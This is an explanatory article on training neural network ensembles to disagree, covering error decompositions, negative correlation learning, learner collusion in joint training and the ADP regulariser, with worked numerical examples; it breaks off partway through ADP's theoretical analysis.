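# Training neural network ensembles to disagree: penalties on output and feature correlation, and what they cost

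## Why shared errors limit an ensemble

In machine learning, an ensemble is a set of models, called members, that perform the same task and pool their predictions, usually by averaging them. The average is often more accurate than a typical member, because the members make partly different mistakes and averaging cancels some of them. Averaging does not remove a mistake that all members share. Since the 1990s, researchers have therefore looked for ways to make members differ. One direct way is to add to the training objective a penalty that grows as the members become more alike.

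### Classifiers and how their ensembles train

Most of these penalties are meant for classifiers, which are networks that assign an input, such as a photograph, to one of several classes, such as "cat" or "lorry". The input passes through a stack of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The list that reaches the final layer is the network's features, a condensed description of the input. In the image classifiers of *DICE* (2021), which penalises similar features, this list has 64, 128 or 256 entries depending on the architecture.

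The final layer turns the features into one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function then exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials. This gives positive class probabilities that add up to one, and the network's prediction is the class with the highest probability.

Training adjusts the network's weights in many small steps, each of which lowers a loss. For classifiers the usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gives to the true class. It is 0 when that probability is 1, about 0.105 at 0.9 and 0.693 at 0.5, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. The other classes affect the loss only by taking probability away from the true one.

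An ensemble of classifiers normally averages its members' probabilities for each class, though some methods, including DICE, average the logits instead. In the standard approach, the members share an architecture and are trained independently. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) describes such members as differing only in their random starting weights and the random order of the data. Simultaneous training instead runs all members on the same batches, with a loss that can include terms linking one member to another. A penalty on similarity between members generally requires simultaneous training, because the members must be compared while they learn.

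### Variance, covariance and a floor under the error

The price of shared errors is easiest to calculate in regression, where each member predicts a single number. Brown, Wyatt and Tiňo (2005), in *Managing Diversity in Regression Ensembles*, set out the standard result, which they credit to Ueda and Nakano (1996). Imagine repeating the whole training many times with fresh data and fresh random starts. A member's bias is the difference between its average prediction over those repetitions and the true value. Its variance is the average squared distance of its predictions from their own average. The covariance of two members measures how far they stray in the same direction at the same time. For M equally weighted members, the expected squared error of the mean prediction is

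$$E\big[(\bar f - t)^2\big] = \overline{\text{bias}}^{\,2} + \frac{1}{M}\,\overline{\text{var}} + \Big(1-\frac{1}{M}\Big)\,\overline{\text{covar}}$$

where $\bar f$ is the ensemble's prediction, $t$ is the true value, and the other bars denote averages over the members (for the covariance, over pairs of members). The fractions come from counting. The variance of a mean of M quantities contains M variances and M(M−1) covariances, all divided by M².

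Suppose an ensemble has five members, each with variance 1, so that covariance equals correlation. If every pair has correlation 0.6, the variance of the average is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68. If every pair has correlation 0.2, it is 0.36. Adding members shrinks only the first term. At correlation 0.6, the variance is 0.64 with ten members and very close to 0.6 with a thousand, but it never falls below 0.6. The average of five members at correlation 0.2 therefore has a lower variance than the average of any number at 0.6, which is the basic argument for reducing correlation instead of adding networks.

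Correlation can also be negative, a possibility that gave negative correlation learning its name. If five members with equal variance had a pairwise correlation of −0.25, the lowest value they can all share, their average would have no variance. Averaging does not reduce the bias term when the members share an architecture and a training recipe, because their biases then coincide.

### The Jensen gap

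A second identity needs no imagined repetitions and holds on every single example. Krogh and Vedelsby proved it for squared error in the mid-1990s:

$$(\bar f - t)^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i (f_i - t)^2 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_i (f_i - \bar f)^2$$

Each member's error is its deviation from the ensemble mean plus the error of that mean. When these errors are squared and averaged over the members, the cross terms vanish because the deviations add up to zero. The members' average squared error therefore equals the squared error of the mean plus the average squared deviation, known as the ambiguity, which measures the members' spread. The ambiguity is never negative, so the ensemble's squared error is never larger than its members' average. This identity holds for any averaged numbers, and *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) applies it to teams of AI models that forecast yes-or-no events.

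Classifiers need a version for other losses. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, use one that works for any strictly convex loss, meaning a loss whose curve bends upwards everywhere:

ensemble loss = average member loss − Jensen gap

The Jensen gap is named after Jensen's inequality, which guarantees that the gap is never negative. With squared error, the gap equals the ambiguity. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), a paper on El Niño forecasting, applies the same expansion to the Brier score, which is squared error summed over all the class probabilities, and the gap is again the members' variance.

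Suppose two members assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 to the true class. Their cross-entropies are 0.105 and 0.693, which average 0.399. The mean probability, 0.7, has a cross-entropy of 0.357, so the gap is 0.043 (figures are rounded). The table compares this case with two variants. Its last column shows what happens if there are only two classes and the other one is true.

| Loss, and what the ensemble averages | Average member loss | Ensemble loss | Gap | Gap if the other class is true |
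|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, probabilities | 0.130 | 0.090 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Cross-entropy, probabilities | 0.399 | 0.357 | 0.043 | 0.294 |
| Cross-entropy, logits | 0.399 | 0.288 | 0.112 | 0.112 |

The middle row is the most common case in practice, but there the benefit of averaging depends on which class is true. The two members disagree by the same amount either way, yet averaging them helps about seven times more when the less favoured class is the true one. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) proves that, in general, the reduction in cross-entropy from averaging probabilities depends on the label. The paper recovers a label-free measure of diversity by changing the averaging rule. For cross-entropy, the new rule is a normalised geometric mean of the probabilities, which amounts to averaging logits. In the example, averaging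 logits gives a lower loss than averaging probabilities when the favoured class is true (0.288 against 0.357) and a higher loss when it is not (1.386 against 1.204), so neither rule is better in both cases.

Cross-entropy on a labelled example depends only on the probability assigned to the true class. If all members assign that class the same probability, averaging their probabilities gives the ensemble the same cross-entropy as its members, however much they differ over the wrong classes.

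Several other measures of diversity are in use, and they give different values. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) takes the entropy of the averaged prediction (a measure of how evenly it spreads over the classes) and subtracts the members' average entropy. For the pair above with two classes, this gives 0.102 whichever class is true. *Diversity and Generalization in Neural Network Ensembles* (Ortega, Cabañas and Masegosa, 2021) uses a scaled variance of the true-class probabilities. For squared error, their variance measure equals the gap, but for cross-entropy it is only a lower bound, 0.025 in the example against an actual gap of 0.043.

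Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, found a case where the gap nearly vanishes in real networks. They studied graph neural networks, which handle data such as molecules and road maps and predict by passing information between neighbouring points of a graph. On the classification tasks, ensembles of five independently trained members gave the correct labels less than 1% more probability than a single network did, compared with roughly 20% in classic computer vision results. Using ten members instead of five changed almost nothing, as one would expect from the covariance formula.

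The members' weights differed. When Vieira and colleagues averaged them into one network, it generally performed worse than a single member, which suggests that members with quite different weights were computing nearly the same function. Their explanation is that passing information between neighbours smooths the predictions and leaves little room for disagreement. Random initialisation therefore does not guarantee useful diversity. Shared errors also make the ensemble unreliable at warning users of mistakes, because users often read the spread between members as a sign of uncertainty, and members that are wrong together show very little spread.

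None of these guarantees applies to accuracy under majority voting. If two of three members are wrong on an example, the vote is also wrong, so its error is 1 while the members' average error is two thirds. Wood and colleagues showed that under right-or-wrong scoring, no combination rule gives a benefit from diversity that doesn't depend on the label.

### Diversity at fixed member quality

At a given average member loss, more diversity means a better ensemble, but the identities don't guarantee that the average member loss stays the same when diversity increases. The minus sign in front of diversity is therefore not a reason to maximise it. Wood and colleagues split the expected loss further, into average bias plus average variance minus diversity (plus irreducible noise), and describe the result as a three-way trade-off. In one of their experiments on handwritten digits, ensembles of very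 small networks had clearly more diversity than ensembles of larger ones, but the ensembles of larger networks performed better because their bias and variance were so much lower.

Brown and colleagues had already pointed out that, for squared error, the members' variance appears in both their average error and the ambiguity, and cancels only when one is subtracted from the other. In the earlier example, five unbiased members with variance 1 and correlation 0.6 have an average error of 1, an ambiguity of 0.32 and an ensemble error of 0.68. If a penalty cuts the correlation to 0.2 but raises each member's variance to 1.89, the ambiguity nearly quadruples, to 1.21. The ensemble error is still 0.68, so judging the penalty by diversity alone would wrongly suggest that it had improved the ensemble.

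In practice, penalties that increase diversity can also change the accuracy of individual members. In the training curves of DICE, a larger weight on the diversity term lowered members' accuracy throughout, while the ensemble's accuracy rose only up to a certain weight. In discussing the theory, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) similarly caution in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* that steps that raise diversity often change bias and variance too, so the net effect could be good or bad. Abe and colleagues found that the effect is often harmful for large networks.

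The ensemble's own loss is the quantity of interest, and Brown and colleagues thought it odd, given the decompositions, that members were not normally trained on it. But according to *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art* (2026), earlier work found that this consistently fails for deep ensembles, and blamed the diversity term in the loss. The 2026 paper, which concerns decoding speech from brain recordings, counters that ordinary independent training already penalizes disagreement. If the ensemble loss is the average member loss minus diversity, then the average member loss is the ensemble loss plus diversity. On this view, the failures come from the particular networks and problems in those studies, not from the objective. The algebra is compatible with both explanations, so only experiments can decide between them.

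Those experiments have to measure confidence as well as accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a classifier calibrated if its probabilities match its success rate, so that of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 are correct. Expected calibration error groups predictions into bins by confidence and averages the difference between confidence and accuracy across bins, weighted by bin size. Temperature scaling takes little computation and adjusts a classifier's confidence without changing its answers, by dividing all the logits by one number chosen on held-out data. A penalty that only makes members less confident may appear to improve calibration until temperature scaling is also applied to the ensemble used for comparison.

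A penalty can act in three places. The oldest penalties compare the members' whole outputs and discourage them from deviating in the same direction. Others push apart only the non-maximal predictions, the probabilities that each member gives to the wrong classes, and are meant to add diversity without lowering accuracy. The rest act on the features, before any class probabilities are computed. The argument for acting that early is that outputs can hide differences between members. Gillis and Trappenberg point out that two networks may agree on the training set while their features differ, and that these differences can make them disagree on unfamiliar inputs.

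## Penalties on the correlation of whole outputs

Negative correlation learning (NCL) is the classic penalty on members' whole outputs. Yong Liu and Xin Yao developed it in the late 1990s and described it in *Ensemble learning via negative correlation* (1999). They built it on squared error, so it is easiest to understand in regression.

### The penalty and its gradient

All members train simultaneously. On an example with target $t$, member $i$ has the loss

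$$E_i = \tfrac{1}{2}(f_i - t)^2 + \lambda\,p_i, \qquad p_i = (f_i - \bar f)\sum_{j \neq i}(f_j - \bar f)$$

where λ sets the strength of the penalty $p_i$. The penalty multiplies the member's deviation from the ensemble mean by the summed deviations of all the other members. But the deviations of the whole ensemble add up to zero, so the others' deviations always sum to minus the member's own. The penalty therefore reduces to

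$$p_i = -(f_i - \bar f)^2$$

A member lowers it by moving further from the mean, on whichever side it already lies.

The gradient depends on how one treats the mean. Changing $f_i$ also shifts $\bar f$ slightly, but the original rule ignores this and treats $\bar f$ and the other outputs as constants. Differentiating the product then gives

$$\frac{\partial E_i}{\partial f_i} = (f_i - t) - \lambda(f_i - \bar f) = (1-\lambda)(f_i - t) + \lambda(\bar f - t)$$

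In the second form, which is easier to interpret, each member learns from a mixture of its own error and the ensemble's error, and λ sets the proportions.

If the mean is allowed to move with $f_i$, the penalty's contribution becomes $-2\lambda(1-1/M)(f_i - \bar f)$. This is equivalent to multiplying λ by 2(1 − 1/M), which is 1 for two members, 1.6 for five and 1.8 for ten. With ten members, a nominal λ of 0.6 acts like 1.08, which is past the point where training breaks down. Values of λ from different implementations are therefore not directly comparable.

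Reeve and Brown (2018), in *Diversity and degrees of freedom in regression ensembles*, note that the original rule matches gradient descent on a single loss for the whole ensemble, apart from a rescaled learning rate. That loss is the members' average squared error minus λ times their ambiguity, and its gradient terms that pass through the ensemble mean cancel.

Suppose the target is 1 and two members output 0.6 and 1.2, so that their mean is 0.9.

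| λ | Gradient for the output 0.6 | Gradient for the output 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.05 |
| 1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Training moves each output against its gradient. At λ = 0 both outputs move toward the target, and at λ = 0.5 they do so more slowly. At λ = 1 both outputs rise because the mean is too low, even though the second output is already too high. The second output changes direction at λ = 2/3, where its gradient is zero. Above that value, training makes the second member less accurate on this example to bring the ensemble mean closer to the target.

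A companion paper, *Simultaneous training of negatively correlated neural networks in an ensemble* (1999), tested the approach on the standard Mackey–Glass forecasting problem and on Australian credit card applications. It reported good generalisation on both.

### The ensemble as one large network

At λ = 1 every member receives the same error signal, $\bar f - t$. The ensemble is then effectively one large network that averages the outputs of M separate blocks. Training minimises the squared error of that average, regardless of how well each block predicts by itself.

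Chen and Yao (2009), in *Regularized negative correlation learning for neural network ensembles*, used this equivalence to explain why NCL tends to fit noise. A large network that only minimises its training error can fit random errors in the targets. They found that choosing λ by cross-validation, which tests each candidate value on held-out parts of the training data, did not solve the problem. Their regularised NCL, which adds a penalty on large weights, improved on plain NCL, especially when the data were noisy.

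Reeve and Brown measured the extra complexity as effective degrees of freedom, the sum over all training examples of how much a model's prediction for an example changes when that example's target changes slightly. For ordinary linear regression, this is the number of parameters. They analysed ensembles whose members have fixed hidden features and learn only their output weights. They proved that as λ rises, the training error falls and the degrees of freedom rise at an increasing rate, and they described diversity as "a form of inverse regularisation".

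The cost of this follows from a classic result by Charles Stein. With N training examples and normally distributed noise of variance σ²,

$$\text{expected true error} = \text{expected training error} + \sigma^2\left(\frac{2\,\text{df}}{N} - 1\right)$$

where df stands for the degrees of freedom. Suppose there are 1,000 examples, the noise variance is 0.1, and a higher λ raises the degrees of freedom from 100 to 200. The second term grows by 0.02, so the change pays only if the training error falls by more than that.

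Reeve and Brown also proved that, for members with fixed features, λ = 1 is never the best choice if the targets contain any noise. They tested this on six data sets, using ensembles of 100 networks with ten hidden units each. On five of the data sets, the test error rose sharply near λ = 1. On the sixth, they needed a finer search to find that the best value was below 1, at about 1 − 10⁻¹².

In Reeve and Brown's setting, lowering λ has the same effect as penalising large weights, apart from a rescaling of the features and of the final prediction. The equivalent weight penalty is (1 − λ)/(M²λ), which is zero at λ = 1. This partly conflicts with Chen and Yao's view that tuning λ is not enough. The results may differ because Chen and Yao trained whole networks, whose hidden features can also fit noise, while the equivalence covers only output weights. Reeve and Brown also tested ensembles of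 30 deep networks with three to five layers. To estimate the degrees of freedom, they added small random changes to the targets, retrained, and measured how far the predictions moved. The estimates again rose with λ, but this does not establish that λ can replace a weight penalty in deep networks.

Some earlier evidence suggested that NCL could be unnecessary. Duell, Fermin and Yao (2006), in *Diversity creation in local search for the evolution of neural network ensembles*, examined a method that combines NCL with evolution. It keeps a population of 25 networks, mutates and briefly trains two offspring per generation, and retains the fittest. Networks that classify the same example correctly share the credit for it, so selection already favours networks that succeed where others fail. Duell and colleagues turned NCL off by setting λ to 0 instead of the usual 0.75, and compared the two versions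 over 30 runs on four small classification problems. With averaged outputs, accuracy on credit card data was 87.6% with NCL and 87.3% without it, and accuracy on heart disease data was 78.9% with NCL and 79.3% without it. None of the differences was statistically significant. On two of the four problems, the members' outputs were more correlated with NCL than without it.

Reeve and Brown's results partly counter the 2006 comparison by Duell and colleagues. If λ controls how closely an ensemble fits its data, the right value depends on the problem. Across 20 regression data sets, cross-validation chose average values from 0.37 to 0.99, while Duell and colleagues tested only 0.75. The penalty printed in their paper also uses deviations from the target instead of from the ensemble mean, which makes it a different penalty unless λ = 1. Still, their comparison suggests that a second source of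 diversity can make NCL redundant.

### Extending the penalty to classifiers

Buschjäger, Pfahler and Morik (2020), in *Generalized Negative Correlation Learning for Deep Ensembling*, extended NCL to other losses. They first expanded the loss around the ensemble's prediction. This gives a diversity term in which the loss's curvature weights the members' squared deviations. For squared error the result is exact and is just NCL. For cross-entropy it is only approximate, and if members average probabilities, the approximation error can grow without limit as the probability of the true class approaches zero. Their final objective avoids both the curvature and the approximation:

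$$\lambda\,\ell(\bar f, t) + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_i \ell(f_i, t)$$

Here ℓ is any suitable loss. The first term is the ensemble's loss and the second is the average member loss, so the objective equals the average member loss minus λ times the Jensen gap. At λ = 0 the members train independently, at λ = 1 they train jointly as one model, and values in between mix the two. With cross-entropy, this is the "modular loss" that Webb and colleagues had proposed in 2019.

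The formula also implies a problem for large networks, which often reach almost zero training loss. If every member's training loss is zero, the Jensen gap on the training data must also be zero, and a diversity term can increase the gap only by making members fit worse. Buschjäger and colleagues observed this trade-off in ensembles of 16 networks on CIFAR-100, a set of 60,000 small photographs in 100 classes. Raising λ always increased diversity and lowered the members' average accuracy, and the best λ was smaller for larger networks.

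*Deep Negative Correlation Classification* (Zhang, Hou and colleagues, 2022) combined an NCL-style term with an architecture that needs less computation. *Robust Regression via Deep Negative Correlation Learning* (2019) had already used a similar "divide and conquer" design for regression. In the classification version, one shared network, the backbone, computes the features. The method splits them into eight non-overlapping groups, trains a separate classifier on each, and averages the eight sets of class probabilities. On ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, it first expands the features to eight times their usual number so that each classifier still receives a full-sized set.

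The diversity term compares the probability $p$ that a classifier gives to the true class with the ensemble's average $\bar p$:

$$d(p, \bar p) = \ln\frac{\bar p}{p} + \frac{p}{\bar p} - 1$$

For the earlier pair of probabilities, 0.9 and 0.5, the distances are 0.034 and 0.051. Their average, 0.043, equals the Jensen gap, as it always does. To encourage diversity, training should subtract λ times this distance from each classifier's cross-entropy. The formula printed in the 2022 paper adds it instead, which would pull the classifiers together, although according to the text a larger λ makes them more diverse. Anyone implementing the method should also consult Zhang and colleagues' 2025 correction to the journal version.

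The most informative comparison uses the same eight-classifier design with λ = 0, because it separates the penalty's effect from the architecture's. The figures are test accuracies in per cent. ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 are standard image networks with 50 and 101 layers.

| Data set and backbone | Ordinary single network | Eight classifiers, λ = 0 | Eight classifiers with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
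| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 77.39 | 78.42 | 79.05 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-101 | 77.78 | 78.48 | 78.82 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 76.14 | 76.51 | 76.82 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-101 | 77.37 | 78.12 | 78.45 |

The penalty adds 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points here, usually less than the change of architecture does. The paper gives single figures with no spread over repeated runs, so it is hard to know how reliable such small gains are. The penalty is also very weak. For these networks, λ rises during training to a maximum of 0.01. At that strength, the penalty changes a classifier's gradient by about 1% at most, unless the classifier's probability for the true class is more than twice the ensemble's. In a separate test with eight narrow networks, the best of six values of λ was 0.0001.

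The efficiency gain is clearer. On ImageNet, the ResNet-50 version has 36.0 million parameters and needs 4.5 billion arithmetic operations per image, compared with 204.8 million and 32.8 billion for eight full networks. But sharing parameters lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100, where the shared version reached 79.05% and eight separate ResNet-50 networks reached 80.26%. Accuracy rose steadily as the classifiers branched off earlier and shared less, reaching 79.70% when they shared 36% of the parameters and 80.04% when they shared 6%.

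Zhang and colleagues also report greater diversity, which they measure by the angle between the classifiers' weight vectors. The angle is difficult to interpret because each classifier uses a different group of features, so the first weight of one classifier has no particular relation to the first weight of another.

These penalties may also improve calibration. In *Diversity Regularization in Deep Ensembles*, Shui, Mozafari and colleagues (2018) trained each member with ordinary cross-entropy plus the original NCL penalty on its class probabilities, with λ = 0.1 and the mean held constant. On CIFAR-100, a single 11-layer network was overconfident, with an expected calibration error of 15.5%. Ensembles of independently trained networks were underconfident, and became more so as members were added.

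| Members | Accuracy, independent | Accuracy, NCL | Calibration error, independent | Calibration error, NCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68.5% | 68.3% | 2.3% | 3.5% |
| 7 | 70.9% | 71.0% | 4.3% | 2.5% |
| 11 | 71.5% | 71.5% | 6.9% | 3.9% |

NCL left accuracy almost unchanged. It made calibration worse with three members and better with seven or eleven. On CIFAR-10, a similar dataset with ten classes, it cut the calibration error from 5.9% to 1.4% even with three members. However, Shui and colleagues did not compare NCL with an independently trained ensemble after temperature scaling, which can correct both underconfidence and overconfidence. So even if the improvement is real, it may not be a reason to train members together.

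*Negatively correlated ensemble against transfer adversarial attacks* (2025) also applies negative correlation to members' outputs, but to defend against inputs that an attacker designs to fool one network and then reuses against another.

### Learner collusion

Joint training on the ensemble's loss (λ = 1) often does much worse than independent training. *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues, 2023) compared the two on ImageNet, using eight network architectures and three to ten members per ensemble. Independent training was more accurate in every comparison, by 4.2 to 13.6 percentage points. For example, an ensemble of five ResNet-18 networks reached 68.10% accuracy with independent training and 62.74% with joint training.

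Their explanation starts from the fact that the joint loss depends only on the members' average. Suppose two members both predict $g$. Adding a constant $c$ to one output and subtracting it from the other gives $g + c$ and $g - c$, which still average $g$, so the ensemble's error does not change. But the measured diversity rises from zero to $c^2$, and the members' average squared error rises by the same amount. The ensemble looks diverse although it contains only one prediction, and averaging cannot cancel any of the mistakes in $g$. Jeffares and colleagues call this learner collusion.

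For this pair, the NCL objective at any λ is

$$(g - t)^2 + (1-\lambda)\,c^2$$

When λ is below 1, offsets raise the objective, so training tends to shrink them. At λ = 1, they have no effect on the objective. Above 1, larger offsets always lower the objective, so it has no minimum. Jeffares and colleagues proved that λ must not exceed 1 for a broad class of losses that includes cross-entropy. Brown and colleagues had earlier derived a looser limit for regression, M/(M − 1). One can obtain this limit by varying one output at a time, which misses the case where members move in opposite directions at the same time.

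The algebra shows that a jointly trained ensemble can have offsets without increasing its training loss, but not that training will produce them or that they do any harm. Jeffares and colleagues looked for evidence of both in small networks trained on four regression data sets, with λ ranging from 0 to 1 and ten runs per setting.

They first found that diversity on test data stayed fairly low for most values of λ, then rose sharply as λ neared 1, often to well above the ensemble's squared error. They explain the sudden rise by rewriting the objective as training each member independently towards a target shifted to compensate for the ensemble's current error. The shift equals that error at λ = 0.75, is nine times as large at 0.99, and grows without limit as λ approaches 1.

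Next, they removed the simplest kind of offset. They calculated how far each member's average prediction lay above or below the ensemble's average and subtracted that difference from all of the member's predictions. This leaves the ensemble's predictions unchanged, but at λ = 1 it typically removed around half of the measured diversity. The other half could be useful disagreement or offsets that vary from example to example, which this test cannot distinguish.

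Finally, they randomly removed 20%, 40% or 60% of the members at test time. If large offsets cancel only when all members are present, removing some should increase the error. The error rose steeply near λ = 1 and changed little at lower values. Together, the three tests are good evidence that training produces offsets, at least in regression.

The evidence that collusion causes the poor accuracy is less direct. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, jointly trained ensembles had a much larger gap between training and test loss, as one would expect if their diversity did not carry over to new data. But joint training differs from independent training in other ways, and these experiments did not test whether accuracy recovers without the offsets. Subtracting the offsets after training could not answer this, because it leaves the ensemble's predictions unchanged. On a regression data set of Facebook data,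 diversity increased sharply with little effect on test error. Jeffares and colleagues think that a single input carried nearly all the useful information there, so genuine diversity would not have helped.

Joint training performs badly even when the ensemble averages probabilities, which gives its members different gradients. This rules out a competing explanation from earlier work, which blamed the identical gradients that all members receive at their outputs when an ensemble averages logits.

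Mild penalties can still help. Collusion typically appeared only as λ approached 1, and ensembles of small, plain convolutional networks had their lowest test loss on CIFAR-10 at intermediate values. Jeffares and colleagues also tried to make full joint training work by leaving out a random 20%, 40% or 60% of members on each training batch, so that members could not rely on one another's offsets. Measured diversity fell considerably, which suggests less collusion. But each member learned from fewer batches and became weaker, which cancelled out the benefit.

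## Penalties on the non-maximal predictions alone

In classification, penalties on whole outputs also push apart the members' probabilities for the true class, on which accurate members should agree. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, proposed the adaptive diversity promoting regulariser (ADP), a penalty that leaves the true class out of the comparison and encourages members to differ in their probabilities for the wrong classes. For example, if every member gives the true class a probability of 0.7, they can each divide the remaining 0.3 differently among the wrong classes without becoming less accurate.

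Pang and colleagues designed ADP as a defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. Such inputs often fool similar networks too. A successful attack has to make some wrong class score higher than the true one, so if the members' highest-scoring wrong classes differ, an attack on one member should be less likely to work on the rest. *Two is Better than One* (Jung and Song, 2025) still lists ADP among the main ensemble defences. But training controls the members' predictions on ordinary images, and their disagreement may not persist once an attacker has changed the image.

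ADP can improve accuracy on ordinary images even though differences over the wrong classes alone leave the Jensen gap for cross-entropy at zero. Suppose two members classify an image of a dog. One gives 0.4 to "dog" and 0.6 to "cat", and the other gives 0.4 to "dog" and 0.6 to "truck". Both are wrong, but their average is 0.4 for "dog" and 0.3 for each of the others, so the ensemble is right. If both had given 0.6 to "cat", the ensemble would have been wrong too.

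### From probabilities to a volume

For each training image, ADP first deletes the true class's entry from every member's list of probabilities. With $C$ classes, this leaves a vector $r_i$ of $C-1$ numbers for member $i$, its remainder. ADP then divides each remainder by its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries:

$$u_i = \frac{r_i}{\lVert r_i\rVert}$$

The resulting vector has length 1 and shows only the proportions in which a member divides its remaining probability. The remainders (0.2, 0.1, 0, 0) and (0.002, 0.001, 0, 0) give the same vector, although the second member is far more confident. Because the length is computed from squared entries, large entries dominate, and the comparison mostly depends on each member's few most likely wrong classes.

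Next, ADP forms an M × M table $G$ of inner products, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $u_i \cdot u_j$. This is the cosine of the angle between the two members' remainders. Pang and colleagues define the ensemble's diversity as the determinant of $G$, which equals the squared volume of the box that the vectors span. With two members the box is a parallelogram, and

$$\det G = 1 - \cos^2\theta$$

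where θ is the angle between the two vectors. The determinant is 0 if the vectors coincide and reaches its maximum of 1 only if they are at right angles. Because probabilities cannot be negative, two remainders are at right angles only if they have no wrong class in common.

With three members and pairwise cosines $a$, $b$ and $c$, the determinant is $1 + 2abc - a^2 - b^2 - c^2$. It can be zero even when no two members are identical. For example, suppose the first member puts its remainder on "cat", the second puts its remainder on "truck", and the third splits its remainder equally between the two. The cosines are 0, 0.71 and 0.71, and the determinant is 0 because the third vector lies in the plane of the other two. A penalty that only summed pairwise similarities would give this ensemble some credit because its first two members differ, while the determinant gives it no credit.

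Pang and colleagues took this measure from determinantal point processes, which are probability models for choosing varied sets of items. Kulesza and Taskar describe these models in *Determinantal point processes for machine learning* (2012), and they used one to pick sentences for news summaries in *Learning Determinantal Point Processes* (2012). The probability of a set is proportional to a determinant with two factors, the quality of the chosen items and their diversity. Quality corresponds to the length of an item's vector, and diversity to the angles between vectors.

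ADP scales every vector to length 1, which leaves only the diversity factor. Without this step, members could increase the determinant just by becoming less confident. Doubling the remainders of two members would multiply the determinant by 16 without changing how they ranked the wrong classes.

### The full loss and the training loop

ADP uses the logarithm of the determinant and adds a second term, the entropy $H$ of the averaged prediction $\bar p$. Training minimises

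$$\sum_{i=1}^{M} -\ln p_i(y) \;-\; \alpha\,H(\bar p)\;-\;\beta\,\ln\det G, \qquad H(\bar p) = -\sum_{c=1}^{C}\bar p(c)\ln \bar p(c)$$

where $p_i(y)$ is member $i$'s probability for the true class, and α and β are weights of zero or more. The first part is the ordinary cross-entropy, summed over the members. If α and β are both zero, nothing links the members, and the procedure is equivalent to independent training.

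The logarithm makes the penalty strongest between similar members. With two members, the slope of $\ln(1-\cos^2\theta)$ with respect to the cosine has a magnitude of about 0.2 at a cosine of 0.1, 4.4 at 0.8 and 99 at 0.99. Untrained classifiers tend to spread their probability almost evenly, which makes their remainders nearly parallel, so the penalty is likely to be strong at the start of training. If two remainders coincide exactly, the logarithm is minus infinity, so an implementation needs a safeguard, such as a small constant added to the determinant.

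The table shows two ensemble members on a five-class problem, both assigning probability 0.7 to the true class. The loss uses α = 2 and β = 0.5, the main setting used by Pang and colleagues.

| First remainder | Second remainder | Determinant | Entropy of the average | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.1, 0, 0) | (0.2, 0.1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.80 | infinite |
| (0.2, 0.1, 0, 0) | (0.1, 0.2, 0, 0) | 0.36 | 0.82 | −0.41 |
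| (0.2, 0.1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0.2, 0.1) | 1 | 1.01 | −1.31 |
| (0.15, 0.15, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0.15, 0.15) | 1 | 1.03 | −1.34 |

In the second row, the inner product of the remainders is 0.04 and each has a squared length of 0.05. The cosine is therefore 0.8, and the determinant is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36. The cross-entropy part of the loss is 0.71 in every row, so the loss differs between rows only because of the two ADP terms.

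The second row also resembles learner collusion. Its averaged prediction is 0.7 for the true class and 0.15 for each of two wrong classes. Two identical members with the remainder (0.15, 0.15, 0, 0) would have the same average but a determinant of 0 instead of 0.36. ADP therefore rewards differences that cancel out in the average on the training images, and its diversity score cannot show whether those differences will help on new ones.

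The training loop is simple. For each batch:

1. All members make predictions on the same images.
2. The program computes the joint loss, including the determinant and the entropy for each image.
3. Each member takes one gradient step on that loss, changing only its own weights and using its own learning rate.
4. Members that have converged stop updating, and the loop ends when all have done so.

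Computing the gradient of the log-determinant requires inverting $G$, which takes a number of operations proportional to the cube of the number of members. $G$ has one row per member rather than one per class, so inverting it takes little computation, and Pang and colleagues measured a modest increase in training time.

Readers comparing ADP results need to know the exact formula used. Mehrtens, González and Mukhopadhyay (2022), in *Improving robustness and calibration in ensembles with diversity regularization*, write the entropy over the wrong classes only. If one also rescales those entries to sum to one, the entropy no longer depends on the members' confidence, which changes its effect. They also report using α = 0.125 and β = 0.5, and describe these as the original values scaled by a quarter, which is correct only if the two weights are swapped.

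### Why ADP needs both terms

Pang and colleagues worked out which predictions minimise the loss, assuming that networks have unlimited capacity and can fit each image separately. Their first theorem shows that with the determinant alone (α = 0), the best solution is for every member to give the true class a probability of 1, as in ordinary training. The determinant depends only on the proportions within the remainder and the cross-entropy only on its total size, so the remainders can be at right angles and still shrink towards zero. Two members that each give the true class 0.999999 can have a determinant of 1, but their disagreement has almost no effect on the average. Strictly, this optimum is a limit, since a remainder of all zeros has no direction.

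The entropy term stops the remainders from vanishing. The second theorem covers this term alone (β = 0). At the optimum, every member gives the true class the same probability $q$, and the averaged prediction spreads the rest evenly over the wrong classes. The value of $q$ satisfies

$$\frac{1}{q} = \frac{\alpha}{M}\,\ln\frac{q\,(C-1)}{1-q}$$

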